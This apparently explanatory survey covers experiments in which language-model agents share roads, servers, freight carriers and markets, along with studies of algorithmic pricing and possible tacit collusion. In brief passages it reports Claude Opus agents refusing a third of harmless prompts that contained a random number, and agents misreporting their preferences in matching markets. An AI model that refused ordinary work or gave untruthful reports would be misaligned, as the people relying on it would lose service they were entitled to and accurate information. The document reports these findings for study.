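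Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, in twelve groups of 20, and paid them a larger bonus for shorter trips. People averaged 62 minutes per trip whether they were given travel times or the tip and warning, the same as a group of 20 choosing roads by coin flip. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. Some people nearly always followed the tip, others nearly always did the opposite, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the session. That variety may have kept the roads balanced. By contrast, 98 of the 100 agents that got the warning followed the tip on fewer than one day in ten.

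Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone saw the tip and warning. The people knew some of the others were AI agents, but not which or how many. There were eight groups of each kind.

| Agents among the 20 | Average trip | People's trips | Agents' trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 | 80.2 |

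The people gradually took over the road that the agents avoided. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the trips last 80 and 40 minutes, so in the last row the people could hardly have done better. They did this without knowing how many agents they faced. Their average guess of the share of agents was between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was 25% or 75%. The averages for whole groups are shorter than the 96 minutes in groups made up only of agents, but they hide the difference between the people's trips and the agents' longer ones. In a real market, the agents' principals would bear the longer trips.

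### Nine jobs and two servers

The agents on the roads reacted to a forecast, and their reaction made it false. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, instead gave agents correct evidence, but the agents still left capacity unused.

Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server B could process two jobs in every round. Server A was down for two rounds and could then process six jobs a round, but the shared status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. When a server received more jobs than it could process, it chose at random which to accept and rejected the rest. Agents could resubmit rejected jobs until the deadline.

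An agent first had to discover that A was working. The researchers tested whether GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that had used only B would try A. None did in 1,152 decisions when the prompt didn't explain that A could recover. When agents received that explanation and a report giving the time of each observation, 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of the Haiku agents tried A.

For the final round, the researchers arranged the earlier choices so that one agent had succeeded at A and nine jobs remained. They then showed all nine agents a record of that success. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs finished is

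min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine agents follow the record and choose A, six jobs finish and B goes unused. If seven choose A and two choose B, eight finish. Each agent would again gain by switching to B if the other eight chose A, because its probability of success would rise from 6/9 to 1. But the nine prompts are identical, so they don't indicate which two agents should choose B.

If the agents have no way to tell themselves apart, their best strategy is for each to pick A with probability 0.74, which finishes 7.40 jobs on average. None of the five models in the main comparison did that well. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every job to A and finished about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88.

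The success record was not harmful in itself. Without it, Sol had finished only 2.12 jobs, because few of its agents risked using A. Sending every job to A also does no harm if A can handle them all in time. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had one more round before the deadline, Haiku still sent every job to A and lost nothing.

### Different numbers for different agents

The agents spread out better when each agent's prompt also included a different random number between 0 and 1, with no explanation of what it was for. To check that the improvement came from the numbers being different, and not just from having a number, the researchers used the same 24 numbers in two ways. All nine agents in a group saw the same number in one setup, and each saw a different number in the other. Each number appeared equally often in both setups, so only the grouping changed.

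| Model and numbers | Choices of A, out of 216 | Jobs finished per group | Groups that finished eight, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, same number | 160 | 5.12 | 0 |
| Sol, different numbers | 158 | 7.25 | 9 |
| Gemini, same number | 142 | 5.50 | 1 |
| Gemini, different numbers | 144 | 7.25 | 13 |

Agents chose A about as often whether they had the same number or different numbers, but groups with different numbers finished about two more jobs. This can happen if, for example, every agent chooses B when its number is above 0.75 and A otherwise. Agents then choose A 75% of the time in both arrangements. Nine agents with different numbers will send about seven jobs to A and two to B, while nine agents with the same number will all use one server. Three quarters of the groups with the same number finish six jobs at A and one quarter finish two at B, which averages five.

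Sol's agents behaved roughly like this. In a separate test, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7 and chose it two thirds of the time otherwise. Ezaki and colleagues report similar behaviour in another of their experiments, where the goal was for a target share of the group to take part. Agents with a shared identifier all made the same choice, while those with private random numbers did about as well as if they had chosen independently at random.

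The method does not work for every model. Haiku kept choosing A whatever number it was given. Luna chose B only 4 times in 216 decisions. Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number, and each refusal counted as waiting. Haiku did spread its jobs when the prompt gave a complete rule, which was to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku both followed this rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. Luna did not benefit from the rule.

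Even if every agent obeys a rule of this kind, it cannot guarantee eight finished jobs, because how many agents draw a low number varies by chance. A dispatcher that assigned B to two agents and A to seven would get eight jobs finished every time, but it would need authority over other principals' agents.

### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. The models were small enough to run on a car or a medical device, with 124 to 410 million parameters. From the number of agents that tried in recent rounds, each model predicts the next number. Outside software then works out q, the probability that demand will fit within capacity according to that prediction. The agent tries to use the resource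 with probability

dq + (1 − d)(1 − q)

where d is its disposition. At d = 1 the agent follows its model's forecast, and at d = 0 it does the opposite. It wins the round if it uses the resource when demand fits, or holds back when demand exceeds capacity.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, with a probability equal to capacity divided by population |
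| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 3 | Different models that all follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups with others of similar disposition |

When capacity was less than about half the population, level 1 overloaded the resource least and level 2 most. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best and overloads nearly disappeared. Johnson attributes this reversal to group size. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. Either group alone overloads a resource with a capacity of two, but not one with a capacity of four. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of six and increased them by 8.9 points at a capacity of ten.

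Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software on all the cars. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because level 1 contains no working language model. Its agents beat the sophisticated ones by choosing at random, with the probability set to exactly the ratio of capacity to population, which the other agents do not know. Levels 2 and 4 are a fairer test of diversity because the agents at both levels adapt. In that comparison, the identical models did worse when the resource was scarce.

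Some agents scored well while the system failed. With a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds at level 5, yet agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. An agent can win by using the resource only when there is no overload, which was the case in 8.5% of rounds, so these agents must have earned at least about nine tenths of their wins by staying away. Unlike the people who took the empty road and arrived sooner, they gained only in the sense that the scoring counts a correct decision to stay away as much as a successful use.

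Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models whose prompts stated the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by a fair coin flip would overload it in 31.25% of rounds, the chance of three or four heads in four flips.

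The gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the runs may also have differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the software added randomness. Personality alone had a much larger effect. With three large-model agents and a capacity of one, overloads ranged from 25% of rounds when all three were cautious to 89% when all were optimists. The comparison with coin flips is more convincing, though it also comes from a few short runs with older models.

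### Diversity, information and capability

Mori and Johnson give a formula that helps to reconcile the findings on diversity. If N agents each request a resource with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For 50 agents, a correlation of only ρ = 0.1 makes the variance 5.9 times as large as it would be for independent choices. Diversity helps if it lowers ρ. Johnson's coin flips are already uncorrelated, so making the agents less alike by using a mixture of models instead could not lower ρ further.

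Mixing different language models does seem to make their choices less alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them only if another player named a different one. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 9% for two different models and 4% for two people. But these were single questions with a huge number of possible answers, and nobody has yet run the two-road experiment with a mixture of models. On the servers, making different choices is not enough, because the agents also have to split in roughly the right proportions.

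More information can help or hurt agents, even in the same market. Ezaki and colleagues first ran a test without a server failure, in which agents saw how many requests each server had received in the last round. All 16 Luna agents chose A, the ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. After a failure, however, agents could use the same counts to learn that A was working again. In one version of that test, Haiku agents missed 20% of their deadlines with the counts and 74% without them. Freight platforms face a similar choice when they decide whether to disclose carriers' free capacity.

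Two other experiments suggest that agents can do better when they see less of what the others do. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how many of each other's past choices ten copies of a small Qwen model could see. In a game where a bar is enjoyable only if it isn't too full, the agents tended to do worse the more they saw. In games that reward agreement, more information helped or made no difference. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found that agents in a routing game played more steadily and closer to equilibrium when they saw little about others' choices. Giving them summaries instead of full transcripts also helped, as did showing them their regret in each round instead of their payoff.

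A format that suits one model may not suit another. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle, where each read the others' positions and then moved forwards, stayed or moved back. When the agents' moves had the stronger of two effects on their positions, GPT agents lined up in all six runs with a numerical summary and in none with a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse. The agents had no goal, so lining up was neither a success nor a failure, but on a road it would be a traffic jam.

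The experiments also don't show that more capable models are generally better or worse at sharing. Ballestero and colleagues found that reasoning models were better at giving different answers, and reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 mini on the roads. But Luna froze only with reasoning switched on, and Sol and Opus crowded onto one server even with reasoning. Reasoning may help an agent see that it should differ from the others without helping it decide which of them should move.

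The tasks also reward different behavior, so an approach that works in one can fail in another. Cautious agents kept overloads low in Mori and Johnson's game, where holding back often earns a point. But the agents that requested the resource least also went long stretches without it, the longest averaging 73.5 rounds. On the servers, a job that waited that long would have missed its deadline.

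## Experiments with language-model agents that buy, supply and hire

The roads and servers were free to use, so only delays and rejections could discourage agents from crowding onto one of them. In a market, a supplier with too many customers can also raise its price, which may send some of them elsewhere. Most of the agents in the following experiments learn only in the weak sense that they react to the history in their prompts, while the underlying model never changes.

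### The first day in the freight market

The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues had fifty shippers and twenty carriers, and its agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten shippers prioritized cost, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten route expertise, while the other ten weighed everything equally. Each prompt listed the carriers' prices, customer ratings, total daily capacities and expertise, and the shipper's last five shipments. The agents kept no notes, so older events could affect them only through prices and ratings.

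On the first day, when the agents had no history to read, many of them already chose the same carrier. Each run used a new set of carriers, and the most popular one received between 14 and 37 of the GPT agents' 50 first choices. In a version with different rating information, the count reached 38, or 76%. Loads average 16 tons, so 37 requests come to nearly 600 tons, more than eight times what the largest carrier can take in a day. In one market that all three models faced, the agents' most common choice under each model was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers. The agents could not see one another's choices, so they agreed because they judged similar lists in similar ways, not because they copied each other.

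### How the crowd spreads out

Ezaki and colleagues measure concentration by the three most popular carriers' share of first choices, giving recent days more weight. With GPT agents, this share fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month. Random choice would give 18%.

In one run, the early favourite's price reached the highest permitted level within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. To see how much of such a decline was due to price, the researchers slowed the price changes to a half and a fifth of their normal speed. On day 2, the favourite's average share was 23% at normal speed, 30% at half speed and 41% at a fifth. By day 30, it was between 15% and 17% at all three speeds. Higher prices sped up the decline, but rejections by full carriers seem to have caused much of it. Prices still rose in the slowest version, so the test doesn't show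 that rejections alone would have been enough to cause the decline.

The crowding also produced some exploration that no agent had planned. When the popular carriers were full or expensive, loads went to new carriers, including some with no reviews that agents might otherwise have avoided forever. The new carriers then collected reviews. One carrier with a true reliability of 90% started with a rating of 25% from four early reviews. It served 81 loads and finished with a rating of 84%.

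This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per ton and unit of distance. The simulation values a delivery at 1.2, but this figure was not in the prompt. In the last week of one run, the shippers that put reliability first paid 1.48 and so lost 0.28 on each delivery, only slightly less than the 0.30 they would have lost by leaving the load behind.

### Longer lists of carriers

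A platform can show each agent only some of the carriers. When GPT agents chose from random lists of three, five or ten, the top three carriers' final share was between 26% and 31%. It rose to 40% with lists of fifteen and 43% with all twenty. The share followed the same pattern with Gemini agents, reaching 51%, but stayed between 25% and 31% with Claude agents at every list length.

Part of the rise occurs because longer lists show the early favourite to more agents. It appears on 15% of three-carrier lists, and agents that see it choose it 57% of the time, so it gets about 9% of first choices. With twenty carriers on the list, every agent sees it and 14% choose it. This greater exposure cannot explain why the choices of Claude agents, which saw the same kinds of list, did not become more concentrated. Shippers using any of the three models earned less with longer lists.

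Ezaki and colleagues advise platforms to show fewer than about ten carriers, but they don't know whether the threshold is ten carriers or half of those available. The difference would be large in a market with thousands of carriers.

The language-model agents still did far better than a fixed formula that ranked carriers identically for every shipper. With twenty carriers on the list, the agents got about 90% of loads delivered and the formula got 23%. The agents all used the same prompt template, so agents that different companies designed separately might agree less on the first day.

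### Four changes to the platform

The researchers then tested four changes in the market with GPT agents and full lists.

| Change | Final share of the top three carriers | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% | Yes |
| Keep the list in a fixed order instead of shuffling it | about 42% | No |
| Show how popular each carrier has been recently | about 44% | No |
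| Divide the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini | 41% | No |

The baseline is 46% here because it includes five more runs. Each change was tested in only five runs, so the last three changes may have modest effects that the experiment could not detect. Mixing the models probably helped little because the models already tended to prefer the same carriers.

Showing remaining capacity cut concentration by about a third and raised the shippers' average gain per ton and unit of distance from 0.19 to 0.41. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the improvement to loads that would otherwise have failed, but that can explain only part of it. The combined gain of shippers and carriers rose by less than the shippers' gain, from 0.63 to 0.76, so carriers must have lost about 0.09. Shippers benefited partly because they no longer bid up the price of a few favourite carriers.

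The platform updated the figures during the day, so agents that chose later saw how much space earlier ones had taken. As with the random numbers on the servers, similar agents had different information and could make different choices. The benefit may be smaller if many agents read the same figure before any of them has booked.

Better information about quality had no detectable effect on concentration, which was about the same whether agents saw customer ratings that kept updating, ratings frozen at their starting values or the carriers' true reliability. But reliability affected only reviews in this simulation and never caused a failed delivery. Accurate ratings could matter more in a real market, where a bad carrier damages or loses goods.

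### Customers' agents and businesses' agents

Simple rules set the carriers' prices in the freight market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used language-model agents on both sides of a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one.

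The customer's gain from a purchase is

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost 11 dollars on average, a customer who pays 10 gains 12 at a restaurant with both amenities and loses 10 at one without music.

With ordinary keyword search, the main commercial models earned more for customers than a rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities. They earned less than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. When the platform gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the random choice and came close to the highest possible total. Much of the loss under keyword search therefore came from failing to find suitable businesses.

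Customers gained less when search results listed more businesses. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports that the total for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

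One reason may be that agents accepted early proposals. Depending on the model and market, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never chose the third. The order of search results affected the leading models much less. A customer loses nothing by accepting the first proposal if the later ones are no better, so these percentages don't measure the customer's loss. But if most agents buy this way, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its offer.

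Each market in this experiment runs once, so no agent learns from one purchase to the next. Bansal and colleagues leave repeated purchases to later work. A customer's agent that kept records might learn that waiting gets better results, or it might return to the same restaurant every time.

### What later tests found

Bansal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, which are now several generations old. Later tests suggest that the strongest bias towards the top of a list remains a problem mainly for small models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order reversed. Five models, all small open ones with at most eight billion parameters, chose the first hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves.

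On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Two models from the same company were no more alike in their preferences for hotel chains than two from different companies. A principal's choice of model can therefore change both how much the principal pays and which suppliers get its business.

Other tests still found strong effects of order. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers were strongly biased towards earlier options. In the trading experiment of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced the opening offers of traders on the other side, although the rules did not require them to stay near it.

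Contacting more trading partners does not ensure that an agent picks the best one. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent using GPT-5.1 with high reasoning talked to 3.8 buyers on average, but sold to the buyer with the highest valuation only 46.5% of the time. An agent that the researchers trained for the task talked to fewer buyers but sold to the highest-valuation buyer more often, because it held out until that buyer raised its offer.

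### Orders that swing when demand is constant

In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide each week how much to order from the next stage up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. A small change in customer demand can grow into large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

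In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents and ran the same 25-week game thirty times. The agents' orders varied from run to run, even though customer demand and prompts were identical. This variation grew from the retailer up to the factory, and it also grew from week to week within a stage. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip.

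To separate the two causes of order swings, let q be an agent's order in a given week and D the whole path of customer demand. Then

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term is the variance that comes from demand, and the second is what remains when demand is fixed. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 4 or 8, and an agent orders that amount plus or minus 3 at random. The first term is 4, the second is 9, and the total variance is 13. If demand were always 4, the first term would be 0 and the second would still be 9.

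The researchers ran this test with a constant demand of 4 cases. Orders still varied between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more further up the chain and later in the game. Because demand was constant, the variation must have come from the agents. For example, a wholesaler's agent might overlook a shipment already on its way and order 10 cases instead of 4. The distributor then sees demand of 10 and orders more from the factory. A few weeks later, the wholesaler has too much stock and stops ordering. In another run, the wholesaler might order 4, and none of this would happen.

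These agents react to their current stock, unfilled orders and recent deliveries. Weeks of experience within a game did not make their orders steadier. Long and colleagues first asked the model ten or a hundred times for each decision and used the most common answer, but the swings in orders remained. This suggests that the swings come from the model's usual way of ordering, not just from an occasional unlucky answer.

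Two other remedies worked. The table gives total costs for the small open model Qwen-3 4B in the standard game, where demand rises from 4 to 8.

| Remedy | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Most expensive of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training on simulated games | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

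The spending limit prevents an agent from placing a huge order when it runs out of stock. Its benefit probably depends on how the limit is set, since Long and colleagues also report that a budget limit saved only 3% with the same model. A limit that is too tight could stop an agent from meeting a real rise in demand.

The training is the clearest case of learning in these experiments, though it happens before the test and the model does not change afterwards. The researchers ran groups of simulated games with varying demand and reinforced the orders that led to lower costs than in the other games. One model learned from all four stages, and each stage then used its own copy.

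When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. They conclude that agents need information about costs across the whole system. But they also scored each agent on its own costs in the training that worked best. The important difference seems to be that the four stages shared one model and learned from each other's experience, which independent companies might find hard to arrange.

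Sharing current customer demand with every agent during the game also cut costs, by between 7% and 38% depending on the model. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its swings helped the older GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did better with current demand alone.

Even without any remedy for its unreliability, Qwen-3 4B had average costs 77% lower than those of student teams playing the same game, and its worst run still cost less than a typical student team's. GPT-5 mini was less reliable, with costs that averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in one run.

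### Job seekers, companies and a central matching system

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether agents can form good matches by negotiating. In each market, five job seekers' agents and five companies' agents had up to thirty rounds to exchange messages, apply for jobs and accept or reject applications. In the other setup, each job seeker's agent submitted a ranked list once, and the Gale–Shapley algorithm computed the matches, with job seekers proposing. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 without reasoning or on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all knew everyone's preferences.

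The researchers ran 100 trials for each of thirty combinations of model, preferences and wording. The problem stayed the same, but the wording set it in a job market, high-school admissions or the allocation of nursery places. The main test was whether the matching was stable, meaning that no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

| Arrangement | Share of trials with a stable matching |
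|---|---|
| Negotiation, with partners paired at random each round | At most 60% in any combination |
| Negotiation, with job seekers choosing whom to contact | Mostly below 70%, but 99% to 100% in three combinations |
| Gale–Shapley algorithm | At least 86% in every combination |

Negotiation could therefore work very well in some markets, but the central algorithm was much more dependable.

The algorithm finds a matching that is stable for the participants' true preferences only if their lists are honest. A job seeker can never gain by lying, but people often lie anyway. In two markets from an earlier experiment with human subjects, about 55% of people reported truthfully, compared with 95% of the agents. Under a variant of the algorithm that can sometimes reward lying, about 70% of people and 87% of agents reported truthfully.

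Under one rule, the Boston mechanism, many agents misreported their preferences by listing a safer company first instead of their favorite. Companies using this rule make final decisions on first choices before they consider anyone's second choice, so a job seeker who honestly lists a popular company first may be rejected and then find that the second choice is already taken. The agents that misreported generally got an equally good or better match.

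The agents sometimes lied even when lying could not help them. Truthful reporting is also the best strategy in top trading cycles, a system in which job seekers in effect trade their priority at different companies, but Gemini agents mostly had truthful reporting rates of only 70% to 90%. Agents were slightly less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries.

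Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. They may have recognised a textbook example, in which case they might not be honest in an unfamiliar system. Results from auctions give some reason to doubt that they would be. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of an item's value in both first-price and second-price auctions, although bidding the full value is best in a second-price auction.

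The job seekers' agents that submitted lists acted only once, and those that negotiated reacted to the conversation so far. None had to learn its principal's preferences from experience. A company that can find out how good a worker is only by hiring them would face the problem described in the theory of competing hirers, where one company's trial can prevent another from learning.

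## Observations of pricing and hiring software in use

Companies have used pricing and hiring software for years, so researchers can study its effects on real customers and job applicants. But researchers often cannot tell whether a program learns from results or follows fixed rules.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. In 2017, pricing software that its vendors say learns from past sales became widely available to the stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) estimated the software's effect on margins, meaning the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price.

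The researchers had no public list of adopters, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title as the study. For each station, they found the week with the sharpest change in each of four habits: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

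Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead. If managers buy the software because competition is growing, for example, it will seem to lower margins. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but does not affect a station's margin in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, and that decision is unlikely to depend on conditions at any one of them. The instrument would fail if headquarters changed its general pricing policy at the same time. The estimated effect depends heavily on the instrument, because in a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found a negligible effect on margins without one.

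With the instrument, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. If margins had risen only because the software tracked costs or demand better, those stations should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

In the draft's two-station markets, the average margin was 8.4 cents a litre where neither station adopted. It was 3.2 cents higher where both adopted, and adoption by only one made no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 0.9 to 5.6 cents, or 10% to 66%. The estimate is imprecise partly because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters.

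### A year's delay

Margins in these markets took about a year to rise clearly. The draft also reports how often a station responded to a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes.

| Time since both stations adopted | Rise in margin, cents per litre | 95% confidence interval | Rise in the chance of a quick matching cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | 6 percentage points |
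| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 | 8 percentage points |
| Over a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 | 23 percentage points |

The delay suggests that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable, as simulated Q-learning sellers do. It also counts against some other explanations. Better cost tracking would probably have raised margins from the start. Assad and colleagues argue that if the programs had overcharged because they had not yet learned to compete, margins would have started high and later fallen.

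But the delay does not prove that the programs learned to collude. The researchers could not see the software or tell how far managers let it set prices on its own. A vendor might have changed its program during the year, or managers might have taken time to trust it. The estimate for the period after the first year comes only from markets that adopted the software early, which may differ from the rest. Prices can also rise slowly without software, as they did over several years under the vitamin cartels of the 1990s.

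Quickly matching a rival's price cuts is also weak evidence of learning. Such matching became more common within six months, before margins had clearly risen, and a fixed rule can do it from its first day. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) has detailed data on which program each Swedish station used between 2021 and 2023. Rule-based programs were widespread, and only a handful of stations used AI. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did.

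The Swedish stations that used AI had somewhat lower margins on average, although their prices were relatively high during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German results, where margins rose only if all the local stations had adopted AI. Few Swedish stations used AI, so most of those that did probably had no AI rival nearby.

### Fixed rules that raise prices

A pricing program can raise prices without learning anything, because other sellers may respond to its rule. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) found that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when sellers compete and none threatens to punish a price cut.

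Suppose coffee brand A sets its price once a week, while coffee brand B's software checks A's price every hour and charges whatever earns B the most in response. For every dollar A adds, B adds 25 cents. A therefore loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would if B's price stayed fixed.

| How B sets its price | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
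| Weekly, at the same time as A | 5.00 | 5.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Hourly, the most profitable reply to A's price | 5.29 | 5.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Hourly, an exact copy of A's price | 7.00 | 7.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

In the last row, B's rule is a single instruction that ignores costs and demand. A knows that B will follow any change, so it chooses the price that maximises the brands' joint profit. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that one firm with a superior algorithm can start this kind of harm to consumers without collusion.

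This explanation fits the German petrol market less well. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices should be highest where the sellers' technology differs most. But when only one of a market's two stations adopted the software, Assad and colleagues found no significant change in margins, either across the market or at the rival station.

On Amazon, many sellers offer the same product and use software to undercut one another. To avoid a price war, some repricing companies offer "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that others will follow. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that competitors do follow. When a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price both eventually rose by 11.4%.

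Suppose two sellers offer an item that costs them 10 dollars, and one customer an hour buys from whichever is cheaper. The sellers take turns repricing, one each hour. Each follows a rule to charge 50 cents less than its rival, but never less than 12 dollars. Both prices soon reach 12 dollars, and each seller makes a profit of 24 dollars a day.

If seller B adds an instruction to return to 20 dollars every midnight, A's software raises its price to 19.50 at one o'clock, B's cuts to 19 at two, and so on until both are back at 12 in the late afternoon. Neither program keeps any record of the day before. The average price customers pay rises to 14.50. A earns 57 dollars a day and B earns 51, so B more than doubles its profit despite losing the midnight sale.

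In the model that best fits Musolff's data, sellers choose a repricing program, which then sets their prices. The model predicts that the average price over a price cycle will equal the monopoly price. If the available programs stay as they are, price cycling and prices could both increase significantly.

### The 23-million-dollar textbook

Two fixed pricing rules can also push prices far above anything a seller would want to charge. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook by Peter Lawrence. Eisen followed the prices for several days and described the pattern in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

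Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Later the same day, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. After n days, bordeebook's price was therefore

p_n = p_0 × (0.9983 × 1.270589)^n ≈ p_0 × 1.268^n

where p_0 is its price at the start. The price rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. It went from $2,198,177.95 on 8 April to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, exactly as the formula predicts for ten days. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

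Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if anyone ordered one, so bordeebook needed a higher price to make a profit. But each round of repricing multiplied the prices by the product of the two factors, which was above 1, so prices grew without limit. If the product had been below 1, they would have shrunk towards zero.

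Nobody tested the two programs against each other, and neither seems to have had a price cap. Learning played no part in the spiral. A program that responded to its sales might even have ended it, since a book priced at $2 million attracts no buyers.

### One vendor advising many landlords

When competitors buy software from the same vendor, the vendor can coordinate their prices directly. The American company RealPage recommends rents to landlords, and tenants have accused it in court of coordinating rents among competing buildings.

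Sellers can share data without sharing an objective. If one program set prices for both coffee brands to maximise their joint profit, the brands would act as a single seller and charge 7 dollars from the first day, without exploration or punishment. If the program instead maximised each brand's profit separately, taking the other's price as given, data from both brands would help it estimate demand, but both would still charge the competitive price of 5 dollars. Two separate programs that reached 7 dollars through repeated trials would be learning independently.

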